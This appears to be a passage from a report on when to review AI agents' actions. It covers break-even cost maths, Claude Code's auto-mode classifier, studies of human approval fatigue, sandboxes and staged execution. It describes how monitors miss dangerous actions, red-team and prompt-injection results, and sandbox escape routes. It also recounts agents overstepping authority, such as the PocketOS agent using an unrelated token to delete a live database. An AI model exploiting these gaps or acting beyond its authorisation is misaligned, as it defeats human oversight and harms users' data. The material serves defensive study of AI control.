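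Even the weakest reviewer in the table is worth the $80 cost, because the review avoids $878 of expected loss. But an expected loss of $5,575 remains, so after such a review the migration should go ahead only if the deployer values it at more than that. The break-even test only compares a check with no check, so it can strongly favour a review that makes the action only slightly safer. A dry run or a fresh backup might remove much more of the loss for a similar price.

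Wrongly blocked work raises the break-even threshold modestly in this case. If the reviewer also blocks 5% of harmless migrations at $400 each, the threshold rises from 0.27% to 0.34% for a reviewer who catches everything, and from 2.0% to 2.5% for one who catches 13.6%. Allowing for the worst cases has a larger effect, lowering the original thresholds to about 0.04% and 0.29% when λ = 0.3.

The cost of a review varies with the work. Xu and colleagues estimate it from US wages, the expected minutes of review and an overhead, and they assume four types of customer with different amounts exposed. If a failure destroyed the whole of the average asset, the break-even probabilities would be:

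| Customer type | Review cost | Average asset exposed | Break-even, perfect reviewer | Break-even, 13.6% caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only | $20 | $2,000 | 1.0% | 7.4% |
| Support operations | $45 | $12,000 | 0.38% | 2.8% |
| Coding | $80 | $35,000 | 0.23% | 1.7% |
| Financial operations | $220 | $250,000 | 0.09% | 0.6% |

The financial review costs eleven times as much as the read-only one but protects 125 times as much, so under these assumptions the most expensive review is the easiest to justify. Most actions put only part of an asset at risk, so a deployer should base the calculation on the amount the particular action could destroy.

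A deployer deciding on checks for its own purposes should put the full loss into the formula. Xu and colleagues instead define L as the claim an insurer would pay, after subtracting a deductible, applying a limit and discounting losses that are hard to trace to the agent. The deductible for the average coding customer is $1,750, so a $1,500 loss would count as zero even though the customer would still have to bear it.

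### Runs with many actions

Checking each action separately against the break-even can miss losses that add up. If each $20 refund has a 1% chance of being wrong, its expected loss is 20 cents, so a $45 review of a single refund is never worthwhile. But a batch of 1,000 such refunds has an expected loss of $200, so one review of the instructions behind the whole batch could easily pay for itself. *CASEL* notes that expected losses add up this way even when the failures are not independent. If the 1% risk comes from a faulty instruction that would make all 1,000 refunds wrong together, the expected loss is still $200, but that failure would cost $20,000, and the allowance for the worst cases makes the review even more valuable.

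An early mistake can also make later actions harmful. An agent that migrates the wrong database may go on to delete what it takes to be an outdated copy. The value of checking the migration then includes preventing the deletion. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that irreversible early errors increase the value of handing over a decision in time. It adds that simple thresholds can be suboptimal even for a single decision and need further justification when used over a whole run.

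Reviewers may not have time to check every action that passes the test. The deployer should then rank the actions by expected saving minus review cost and work down the list. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* proves that, in this situation, each additional review saves no more than the one before. A larger budget adds to the cases reviewed without displacing any. The first few hours of a reviewer's week are therefore likely to do the most good, if the ranking is sound.

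### A test on recorded runs

Xu and colleagues used 1,000 recorded runs of coding agents to compare ways of choosing what to check. One policy intervened whenever the agent used a tool for deletion, databases or finance. Their economic rule intervened only when the expected saving exceeded the assumed cost of intervening. A third policy followed the recommendations of a panel of AI reviewers.

| Policy | Runs with an intervention | CVaR95 |
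|---|---|---|
| Blocking by tool type | 25.7% | $5,018 |
| Economic rule | 18.8% | $3,069 |
| AI review panel | 51.3% | about $3,100 |

The economic rule led to a smaller tail loss than blocking by tool type and required about a quarter fewer interventions. The AI panel's tail loss was nearly the same as the economic rule's, but the panel intervened 513 times, compared with 188 for the rule. At $80 per intervention, the panel would have cost about $26,000 more.

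This result is encouraging for selective checking, since a tool's name is a poor guide to how much a call could destroy. But the test gives the economic rule a considerable advantage, because the rule chooses runs using the same assumed losses and costs that the test uses to score it, while the other two policies choose on different grounds. A fairer comparison would score all three against losses from a different source.

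The size of the improvement also depends largely on an assumption. CVaR95 fell by 72%, which implies a starting value of about $11,000, and the calculation assumes that a control removes 72% of a preventable loss. If the rule picks out nearly all of the 50 costliest runs, the calculation removes 72% of the loss from each, so CVaR95 has to fall by about that much. The test therefore shows that the rule can find the runs with the highest assumed losses, but not how much of those losses a reviewer would prevent. If the control removed only 13.6% of each loss, the same selection would leave a CVaR95 of about $9,500.

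Nobody lost money in the recorded runs. Xu and colleagues assigned dollar losses to them using scenarios, such as an average loss of $24,300 per claim for coding work, and checked the scale of these amounts against 31 public incidents. These included Knight Capital's $460 million loss from faulty automated trading and the $812 that Air Canada owed over its chatbot's answer. The incidents show that losses of this size are possible, but not how often coding agents cause them. The amounts assigned to runs are also expected losses, so a run with a 22% chance of losing $29,200 is counted as $6,453. A CVaR95 calculated from these amounts therefore understates how much someone would have to pay for the worst runs.

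The researchers repeated the comparison 500 times with random changes to loss sizes, intervention costs, the ease of proving a claim and the classification of dangerous tools. The main ordering of the policies stayed the same, which is evidence that the result does not depend on any single dollar figure. However, the inputs they list as varied do not include the control's 72% effectiveness, which affects the size of the improvement most.

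### What the experts checked

Xu and colleagues also report that expert auditors accepted 295 of 300 labels unchanged. The auditors worked from a sheet that already contained suggested labels, and a second expert confirmed the suggestions without changing any. People tend to agree with a proposed answer when they see one, so having two experts label the runs independently would have been stronger evidence.

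The experts' answers to the separate questions were less uniform. They agreed with the assigned risk category in 92.7% of cases. They at least partly endorsed the reasoning behind the loss in every case, but fully endorsed it in only 53.7%. They agreed with every recommendation on whether to intervene, but they were asked whether the recommendation followed from a positive net saving, which depends on the assumed amounts.

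The sample was not random either. It contained all 117 high-risk runs, all 12 low-risk runs and 171 medium-risk runs that the researchers chose partly because they had a nonzero claim or a positive value from control. This is a reasonable way to inspect the cases that matter most to an insurer, but a poor way to find dangerous runs that the rules wrongly labelled as costing nothing, which an economic rule would let through. The audit supports the logic of the labelling rules but, as the researchers acknowledge, does not validate the dollar amounts.

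### A probability that nobody measures well

Applying the rule requires the probability that a particular action will cause a particular loss, and there is little data for estimating it. DataSync calculates this probability from the session risk R alone. On the 5,000 recorded coding runs mentioned earlier, Xu and colleagues found that R by itself had an AUC of only 0.548, compared with 0.637 for the full score. Converting R into a probability with a rising curve cannot improve its AUC, because it leaves the order of the runs unchanged.

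A score that ranks every run correctly can still overstate each probability tenfold, and the break-even test would then lead to far too many reviews. These experiments also measure failed tasks rather than losses, and a coding agent can complete its task but delete somebody's data along the way. In customer service, failed tasks may even be less likely to cause losses, because some fail when a policy stops the agent from acting at all. Xu and colleagues therefore recommend fitting the conversion separately for each kind of work.

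Rare losses take many runs to measure. If an agent completes n comparable runs without a loss, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval for its loss probability is about 3/n. To show that the probability is below the 0.27% break-even for a perfect $80 review, a deployer would need about 1,100 runs without a loss. With $2.92 million at stake instead of $29,200, it would need about 110,000. The runs also have to be comparable, because a new model, a wider permission or a different kind of customer can change the probability and make much of the old record uninformative.

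Xu and colleagues reach a related conclusion about insurance. Their statistical guarantee applies only to an agent in a defined role, with fixed tasks and bounded permissions, which excludes general-purpose agents. All else being equal, the number of runs the guarantee requires grows with the fourth power of the largest possible loss.

Checks make loss data harder to interpret, because when a reviewer stops an action, nobody learns for certain whether it would have caused a loss. A deployer that looks only at actual losses may conclude that the agent is safe and remove the reviews that were preventing further losses. It should record what the reviewers blocked and later have someone judge whether each block was right. Xu and colleagues likewise suggest updating the estimates with near misses as well as claims.

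Many decisions don't need a precise probability. The DataSync estimate could be 80 times too high and an $80 review that catches every dangerous action would still break even. If the reviewer catches only 13.6% of dangerous actions, the estimate could still be 11 times too high. For a customer e-mail that could lose at most $500, a $45 review is worthwhile only if the chance of harm is at least 9% with the perfect reviewer, or 66% with the weaker one.

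The hard cases lie between these, where the plausible range for p includes the break-even value. For a support action with $12,000 at stake, the thresholds are 0.38% and 2.8%, and a deployer may not know where its agent's p falls relative to them. It can review a random sample of such actions, which costs less than reviewing all of them and gives a first estimate of how many are dangerous. The estimate will be too low if the reviewers miss most of the dangerous ones.

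## Review by a person or a classifier before the action runs

A review gate blocks an action until a person or a classifier approves it. The break-even calculation depends on the share of dangerous actions that these gates catch, and measurements of that share range from under 14% to over 90%. Much of this variation comes from who reviews the action and what they are shown.

The best-documented example of this kind of review is in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* explains that in manual mode, Claude Code asks the user before most actions that edit files, run shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) or reach the network. In auto mode, a second language model acting as a classifier reviews actions instead of the user. Anthropic made auto mode the default for individual and team plans in August 2026. According to the *Claude Code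 Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive sessions on every plan start in auto mode from version 2.1.283.

### How auto mode works

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) describes three routes an action can take:

- Tools that cannot change anything, such as file searches, run without review. So do actions that match a narrow rule the user has written. Auto mode sets aside broad rules, such as one that allows every Python script, because they would exempt the most damaging commands.
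- Edits to files inside the project run without review, because the user can inspect them through version control.
- Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests, calls to outside services and changes to files elsewhere on the computer.

The exemption for project files is safe only to the extent that version control can restore them. A local database or an unsaved draft in the same folder may have no earlier copy.

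The classifier works in two stages. It first gives a quick yes or no, without written reasoning, and leans towards blocking. If it flags the action, it reads the same material again and reasons step by step before deciding. Most actions pass the quick stage, so the slower stage rarely runs.

The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode is instructed to compare an action's real effect with what the user authorised. By default, it blocks irreversible destruction, weakening security and deploying to production, unless an exception or the user's own request covers the action. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the classifier is designed never to approve sending code or secrets outside, even at the user's request, so the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. One of Anthropic's examples is an agent that meets a login error and starts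 searching for other credentials, which is similar to what the agent at PocketOS did.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its calls. Anthropic removes the explanations so that they cannot sway the classifier toward a bad decision, and the results because an attacker may have planted instructions in them. These removals also mean that if the user says "cancel my job" and the agent tries to cancel a job with a particular number, the classifier cannot determine whether the agent looked the number up or invented it.

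When the classifier blocks an action, Claude Code returns the reason to the agent with an instruction to find a safer approach. The session continues, so the agent can usually recover from a mistaken block with one retry. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. If the agent is running unattended, Claude Code ends the run instead.

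### How often people stop a dangerous command

People who see many approval requests tend to stop paying attention to what they approve, and Anthropic built auto mode largely because of this approval fatigue. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) notes that the reviewer is also using the agent to get a job done, so oversight competes with that work.

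Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic. This figure alone says little about how carefully they review, because most requests are harmless. If one request in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9%. The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of single requests, which shows that they engage with plans. But people reject plans for many reasons besides danger, so the difference doesn't show that they would notice a destructive step in one.

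To measure how often people approve dangerous commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did not run anything dangerous.

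Only 143 testers (13.6%) stopped the command. Auto mode blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands. The published counts give the full breakdown:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the classifier and these testers would have raised the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%, because the testers stopped just six of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed.

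The testers also did worse as sessions went on. They blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, but part of the drop may be because people who click quickly get through more prompts, and so make up more of the testers who reached 50.

Anthropic sells Claude Code and published the study to explain a change to the product. The testers had none of their own data at risk, which probably made them less careful than someone looking after a live database, although knowing they were being evaluated should have made them more careful. The post also doesn't report false alarms for either side of the comparison, and a gate that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The 13.6% is therefore a reasonable estimate only for people clicking through routine prompts.

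Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded the harm in each and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode and the comparison covers only flagged sessions. If the safety systems flag more harmless sessions in auto mode, that could partly explain its lower figure.

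Independent studies also find inattention, though less of it. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approve at least one type of action without close review. The figure was similar among developers who carefully review most or all of the agent's code (61%) and the rest (67%), and the difference could easily be chance. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems with agents were more likely to approve without close review (70%) than those who did not (43%). These are self-reports, and approving a familiar command without close review can be sensible. However, 21% said they often approve access to passwords and other sensitive files this way.

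In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. Participants who had to approve every action stopped 59.6% of these seven actions, far more than the 13.6% in Anthropic's study. The prompts described each action in plain language, and there were only 18, which left little time for fatigue. Some of the seven were things a participant might have wanted, such as $12 travel insurance, but 12 of 34 participants also approved the permanent deletion of an old work timesheet that nobody had asked the assistant to delete.

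### How often the classifier is wrong

The false negative rate is the share of dangerous actions a gate lets through, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless actions it blocks. In March 2026 Anthropic measured the false positive rate on 10,000 tool calls from its employees' sessions. It measured the false negative rate on 52 real "overeager" actions, in which the agent tried to help but went beyond what the user had authorised.

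| | Harmless actions blocked | Overeager actions allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Quick stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions and 10 of them are dangerous. The full gate stops about 8 of the 10. It also blocks 0.4% of the other 9,990, which is about 40 harmless actions. Only about one block in six is therefore justified, although the gate is right about 99.6% of the time. The proportion depends on how common dangerous actions are:

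| Dangerous actions in 10,000 | Dangerous actions stopped | Harmless actions blocked | Share of blocks that are justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 40 | 2% |
| 10 | 8.3 | 40 | 17% |
| 100 | 83 | 40 | 68% |

A person who had to review every block would soon learn that most are mistakes and might start overriding them by habit. Sending blocked actions back to the agent first avoids much of this. The dangerous actions that review misses are a more serious problem because they accumulate. At the same rate of danger, about 170 dangerous actions would get through for every million that a company's agents take.

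Using the quick stage alone, the gate in the example would stop about one more dangerous action but block about 810 more harmless ones. If each mistaken block costs $1 in delay, this stricter gate is worth having when a dangerous action would cost more than about $780 on average. It therefore makes sense for an agent that can reach a production database, but not for one that can only damage a test copy. However, the difference in catch rate comes from only about five of the 52 cases.

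With only 52 cases, nine misses are compatible with a true false negative rate anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The cases also came from actions that an employee had refused or somebody had flagged afterwards, so they leave out any that nobody noticed. The gate missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data outside, which Anthropic generated.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly decided that the user had consented to it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) hasn't agreed to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions, but every fix it found did more harm than good.

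In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this weakness independently. They wrote 128 requests for system maintenance work in which the user's goal was clear but the target, extent or risk was not. In response, the agent took 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode let through 81% of those that exceeded the user's authority. More than a third of the 253 were edits inside the project, which never reach the classifier. The classifier reviewed 160 actions, missing 70.3% of the dangerous ones and blocking 31.9% of the harmless ones.

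Ji and colleagues chose these requests to be difficult, so the results do not contradict the 17% measured on real sessions. The test also predates several changes to the classifier, but it does suggest that a gate's error rate depends as much on the user's instructions as on the gate. A deployer can probably lower the error rate at no cost by naming the exact database or branch the agent may change.

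Anthropic has since had Apollo Research, an AI safety firm, attack the classifier in a two-week exercise. Afterwards, the classifier's miss rate on synthetic attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic had seen some of those attacks while revising it. Among the attacks Anthropic had not seen, the revised classifier caught about half of those the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. The improvement therefore seems to come from more than memorising known attacks.

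### Other vendors' gates

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar feature in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Codex runs most actions in a sandbox, which restricts the files and networks the agent can reach. Only actions that need to cross that boundary go to a separate agent for review. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to review. The reviewer approved 713 and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three. Manual approval would have interrupted the user 720 times.

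OpenAI's reviewer receives more information than Anthropic's classifier does. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, it gets the agent's visible messages and relevant tool results, and can make read-only checks. This helps it establish what an action would affect, but also exposes it to any text in those results. The agent's turn ends after three refusals in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews. After a refusal, a user can approve that exact action once, and the reviewer then reviews it again, taking the approval into account.

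Trębacz and colleagues report that the reviewer caught 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions and approved 99.1% of real requests that users had approved. The approval figure measures agreement with users more than accuracy, since users approve nearly everything. Trębacz and colleagues also say that testers misled the reviewer, and that they do not expect such systems to give firm guarantees.

A test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs compared the two products on prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in a web page or other content redirect the agent. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. But only 0.09% of attacks on average succeeded against the Claude models without any gate, so the result shows little about what auto mode adds. The OpenAI results show more about what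 a gate adds, because Auto-review cut the attack success rate from 19.03% to 5.83%, or by about two-thirds. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published these numbers.

### Asking people fewer questions

Human reviewers get tired, so sending them more actions can make a system less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models this fatigue and finds that safety is highest when only some actions are escalated. The result comes from a model rather than a study of real reviewers, but the rates from Anthropic's experiment suggest the same thing.

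Suppose an agent proposes 500 actions in a session, five of them dangerous and spread evenly. A reviewer who catches 17% of the dangerous ones in the first 50 prompts and 5% after that will stop about 0.3 of the five on average. If a filter instead picks out 50 actions for review, including four of the five dangerous ones, and lets the rest run, the same reviewer will stop about 0.7. The reviewer then catches about twice as many dangerous actions while checking a tenth as many in total. Most of the dangerous actions still run, which is a reason to have the filter block the clearest cases itself.

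In Yan's experiment, screening actions with a model first did not make people better at stopping those that went beyond the task. In one group, a model approved eight of the 18 actions and passed the other ten to the participant, including all seven that went beyond the task. Participants stopped 53.9% of those seven, no better than the people who answered all 18 prompts. Eighteen prompts may be too few for fatigue to matter, but the result shows that people can still approve actions that a model has correctly passed to them for review.

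Yan also tried letting participants set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. They therefore still had to make most decisions as they came up, and they stopped only about 40% of the actions that went beyond the task. A deployer that wants to always prevent an action should set that rule itself and not count on users to do so.

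Deployers can also ask people for fewer approvals by grouping small decisions into larger ones. A person can approve a plan for a whole migration instead of forty separate commands, and the 39% rejection rate suggests that people do read plans. The agent may still depart from the plan, so the deployer also needs an automatic check on the individual actions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes related designs from other vendors. Amazon's Bedrock Agents lets a reviewer approve an action or change its details before it runs, and Microsoft argues for escalating only high-impact or uncertain actions.

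### Showing the consequence

Permission prompts usually show a command, which often reveals little about what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. User review was a factor in 105 of them. In 80, the user had allowed actions automatically, and in 31, the prompt gave too little information for a sound decision. At PocketOS, Crane would have learned less from a prompt showing the operation "volumeDelete" and a long identifier than from one reading "deletes the live customer database and its backups".

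In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how much knowing a command's effects helps an automated reviewer. Their system, Caper, first runs each shell command in an isolated environment with no network access. It then gives the reviewing model a short report of which files changed, which secrets the command read and which connections it attempted. If the model rejects the command, Caper restores the earlier state and returns the reason to the agent.

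The researchers built 102 tasks in which a tool the user asked for would also destroy a protected file. Each task had a harmless version with the same request and command, and only the tool's code differed.

| What the reviewing model received | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation and the command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
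| The same, plus observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Predicting a command's effects prevented slightly more harm than observing them in a sandbox, but the model remained so uncertain that it also blocked most of the harmless counterparts. Observing the effects let it distinguish harmful commands from harmless ones. The sandbox added about half a second to each approved command.

On SABER, a set of 682 tasks that other researchers wrote, 6.7% of tasks ended in harm with Caper and 14.8% with auto mode. The agent and the classifier both used models from companies other than Anthropic, so this comparison doesn't test auto mode as Anthropic sells it. When Wu, Chen and colleagues replaced Claude Code's built-in classifier with Caper and kept the same models, the harm rate fell from 14.8% to 10.0%. Caper is limited for irreversible actions because it can preview a change to local files but can't send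 a real e-mail or payment to see what happens.

The evidence that people benefit in the same way is weaker. In the survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues, developers who inspect diffs, which show the lines a change adds and removes, were less likely to approve destructive commands without close review. These developers may just be more careful, and the researchers leave open whether previews lead to better decisions. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that approval prompts should also show whether the user could recover from the action. This would at least give the reviewer a reason to slow down for the few requests that matter most.

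### Reserving people for the highest stakes

Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, and said in March that auto mode does not replace careful human review of such systems. This advice seems at odds with a study in which people caught 13.6% of dangerous commands. It could still be sound if careful review of one important change works much better than answering a stream of prompts. That is plausible, but the study did not test it.

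Claude Code lets a deployer split review between a person and a classifier. According to Anthropic's *Configure auto mode*, rules that forbid an action or require a person's approval apply before the classifier reviews it. A deployer can therefore require approval for every production migration or large payment and leave routine commands to the classifier. Approval rules should cover actions on the list of irreversible actions, but few enough that the reviewer has time to check the target, backup and effect of each one.

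The deployer can measure its own reviewers much as Anthropic did, by occasionally inserting a dangerous-looking request that runs nothing if someone approves it. Even a few dozen such requests would show whether the reviewers catch closer to one in ten or nine in ten. The break-even calculation should use that figure instead of one from paid testers.

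## Sandboxes, staged execution and refusal

A review gate works only if a person or model judges each action correctly. Other checks limit the damage even when that judgment is wrong or missing. A sandbox restricts what the agent can reach, staged execution lets only part of an action take effect at first, and refusal replaces the action with a less powerful one.

### What a sandbox isolates

The deployer sets a sandbox's limits in advance. According to Anthropic's *Sandboxing*, the operating system enforces these limits on Claude Code's shell commands, so the user doesn't have to approve each one.

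File isolation limits what the agent can read and change. Cursor's sandbox lets commands work inside the project but stops them from writing outside approved paths or freely reading protected files. NVIDIA recommends blocking writes to certain sensitive locations even when the user approves them. If an agent can put an altered copy of a common program, such as Python, in the user's own program folder, that copy may later run outside the sandbox.

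Network isolation lets the agent connect only to approved servers. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* points out that file isolation and network isolation each fail without the other. Without network isolation, an agent can send out any secret it can read, and without file isolation, it can alter the system to escape the sandbox and gain network access.

Credential isolation keeps passwords and access tokens out of the agent's reach. Software outside the sandbox holds them and adds them only to requests that it accepts. In the web version of Claude Code, for example, a proxy checks which branch the agent is pushing code to before adding the user's GitHub login. At PocketOS, hiding the file that contained the Railway token would have prevented the deletion, but a sandbox that only restricted writing to files would not have.

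Fokou's system takes this further by leaving all execution to a separate program. To test it, he assumed an attacker already controlled the model and sent 280 harmful requests straight to that program, which blocked 98.9% of them. That figure measures how well the program's rules and classifiers recognised the attacks, so it shows less about the separation itself.

### Costs and gaps

Anthropic's *Making Claude Code more secure and autonomous with sandboxing* reports that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84% in internal use. Cursor reports that its sandboxed agents stop 40% less often than unsandboxed ones. The companies measured different events in different products, so the gap doesn't show that one sandbox is better. The results may depend heavily on how often the work needs internet access, the most common reason Cursor's sandboxed agents ask for approval.

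Neither figure measures harm, and a looser sandbox would produce even fewer prompts. But an 84% cut should help the person who answers them, because 16 prompts in place of every 100 are few enough to avoid most of the fatigue that Anthropic's paid testers showed in long sessions.

The main difficulty is setting up the sandbox and keeping it usable. Every program, package and server the agent legitimately needs has to be inside the sandbox or on an approved list, and the work stops if one is missing. Docker's *A New Approach for Coding Agent Safety* claims that sandboxes built on the operating system cause constant prompts for this reason, and recommends putting the agent's whole working environment in a container. Docker sells containers, but the problem it describes is consistent with Cursor's remaining prompts.

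A sandbox may also restrict only some of an agent's tools. Anthropic warns that Claude Code's sandbox for shell commands doesn't restrict the built-in file tools, MCP servers or hooks (scripts that run automatically at set points). To contain those, a deployer has to isolate the whole program. Even then, the agent can leak data through any network connection it is allowed to use, and it can damage any project folder it is allowed to change.

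A sandbox cannot contain actions whose purpose is to affect someone outside it, such as e-mailing a customer or paying a supplier. The deployer has to allow these actions through, which means that mistaken e-mails and payments can get through too. Restricting the agent's permissions can limit the harm. For example, a token that authorizes payments only to existing suppliers, up to $500 each day, caps the loss from a mistaken payment but does not prevent the mistake.

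Only about 7% of the coding actions in OpenAI's sample had to leave the sandbox. The share would be much higher for an agent that answers customers or pays invoices, so a sandbox helps least with agents whose ordinary work is irreversible.

### Letting an action take effect in stages

Staged execution divides an action so that the deployer can learn something before all of it becomes final. Suppose an agent has to migrate 1,000 records. There is a 5% chance that its script is faulty, and a faulty script ruins every record it touches at a cost of $100 each. Running the whole migration at once has an expected loss of

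0.05 × 1,000 × $100 = $5,000

The agent could instead migrate 10 records and stop for a check that has a 90% chance of noticing a fault. If the script is faulty, the first 10 records cost $1,000. One time in ten, the check misses the fault and the other 990 records cost a further $99,000. The expected loss is now

0.05 × ($1,000 + 0.10 × $99,000) = $545

Staging is therefore worthwhile as long as the delay and checking cost no more than $4,455. The table compares it with two variations, assuming that each check has a 90% chance of noticing a fault, independently of the other checks.

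| Plan | Expected loss | CVaR95 | Chance of losing all 1,000 records |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 at once | $5,000 | $100,000 | 5% |
| 10, then 990 | $545 | $10,900 | 0.5% |
| 10, then 100, then 890 | $145 | $2,890 | 0.05% |
| Dry run on a copy, then all 1,000 | $500 | $10,000 | 0.5% |

The dry run saves only $45 more than the small first batch, because most of the remaining loss comes from faults that the check misses. In practice a dry run may also miss more faults, because a copy can lack the live system's triggers, permissions or unusual records, and a tool's own dry-run option may not run the code that fails. The three-stage plan looks best, but its second check may well miss the same faults as the first, and the extra stage would then add little.

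Small batches work well against faults that affect most records. If a fault affects only 1% of them, a random batch of 10 has a 9.6% chance of containing at least one bad record, and the deployer would need a batch of about 300 for a 95% chance. Such a fault also does less harm, about $1,000 over the whole migration. A deployer can improve the chance of catching it by including unusual records in the first batch, such as the oldest record and one with missing fields.

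Staged execution works only when an action can be divided into parts, unlike the deletion at PocketOS. The loss must also grow with the number of parts completed, but if an agent sends out a confidential file, the first batch of ten recipients may already do most of the damage.

When an action can't be divided, the agent may still be able to prepare it fully and leave the final step for later. It can draft a contract without sending it, or run a database transaction, in which changes take effect only on a final command. A reviewer can then inspect the finished result. But circumstances may change between preparation and the final step. For example, an agent might prepare to delete 40 inactive accounts, and one of the customers might log in before anyone approves the deletion. The software should check whether anything relevant has changed since preparation and start again if it has, which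 takes extra time on busy systems.

A mandatory delay holds an action for a fixed period in which someone can cancel it, as Railway's 48-hour wait does for deletions. Delaying a deletion costs the deployer only storage, but delaying a payment due today can make it late. The safeguard fails if nobody checks the pending action or if the agent's own credentials let it skip the wait.

### The value of waiting

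Delays and small batches have the same economic justification, which comes from work on environmental decisions. Arrow and Fisher (1974), as summarised in *Metis AI* (Li, 2026), found that when a decision is irreversible and its consequences are uncertain, keeping the choice open has a positive value because new information may arrive. They called this quasi-option value. Henry (1974), in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*, independently reached a similar conclusion. He showed that replacing uncertain outcomes with their averages biases the choice towards the irreversible option.

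Suppose an agent proposes to delete an old archive, which would save $2,000 in storage. There is a 10% chance that next month's audit will require the archive, and losing it would then cost $15,000. Keeping it until the audit costs $100.

- Deleting it now is worth $2,000 − 0.10 × $15,000 = $500 on average. A deployer that only asks whether the expected benefit is positive will delete it.
- Waiting a month and then deleting it whatever the auditors say is worth $1,900 − $1,500 = $400.
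- Waiting a month and deleting it only if the auditors don't need it is worth 0.90 × $1,900 = $1,710.

The quasi-option value is the difference between the last two figures, $1,310. It comes entirely from being able to act on the audit's result. If the audit had already happened, or if nobody would tell the agent about it, waiting would waste $100. The agent would also have little reason to wait if the deployer could cheaply restore the archive after a mistaken deletion.

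Li concludes that systems built to maximise expected value commit too early because they treat the decision as a single calculation. The example supports a narrower conclusion, that expected value gives the right answer as long as the options compared include waiting and then deciding. But an agent's tools often don't offer that option, so the deployer has to add it.

### Monitoring an action that takes no time

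Waiting helps only if there is time to learn something before the commit point. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) use this point to argue that no amount of monitoring while an agent runs can lower the probability of irreversible actions, such as executed trades and sent payments, and that only measures built in beforehand can. They are economists at the US Federal Reserve, writing in a personal capacity.

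In their model, catastrophic commits arrive at random at a rate Λ, called the hazard. The probability of at least one by time T is

1 − e^(−ΛT)

If Λ is 0.01 per day, the probability over 30 days is about 26%. The model assumes a commit takes no time and Λ depends only on which actions the agent can take. Adding monitors, checking more often or lowering the alarm threshold therefore leaves the 26% unchanged. Taking the action away from the agent reduces Λ to zero.

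A built-in delay between starting an action and its becoming irrevocable gives a monitor time to detect a problem and cancel the action. Nagaraj and Lee count settlement delays, confirmation steps and staged commits as prevention because someone has to design them into the system before the agent runs.

The weak point is the assumption that control doesn't affect the hazard. A probability that nothing can influence during the run is the same under every monitoring policy, so the result is a corollary of the assumption, as Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge. Their simulation doesn't test the assumption, because it draws the time of each commit without reference to the monitors.

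They defend the assumption by pointing out that a monitor can detect an instantaneous commit only when it happens, which is too late. That is true of the commit, but the trace often contains earlier warning signs. At PocketOS, a monitor that ended the session when the agent picked up the unrelated token would have prevented the deletion, however fast it was.

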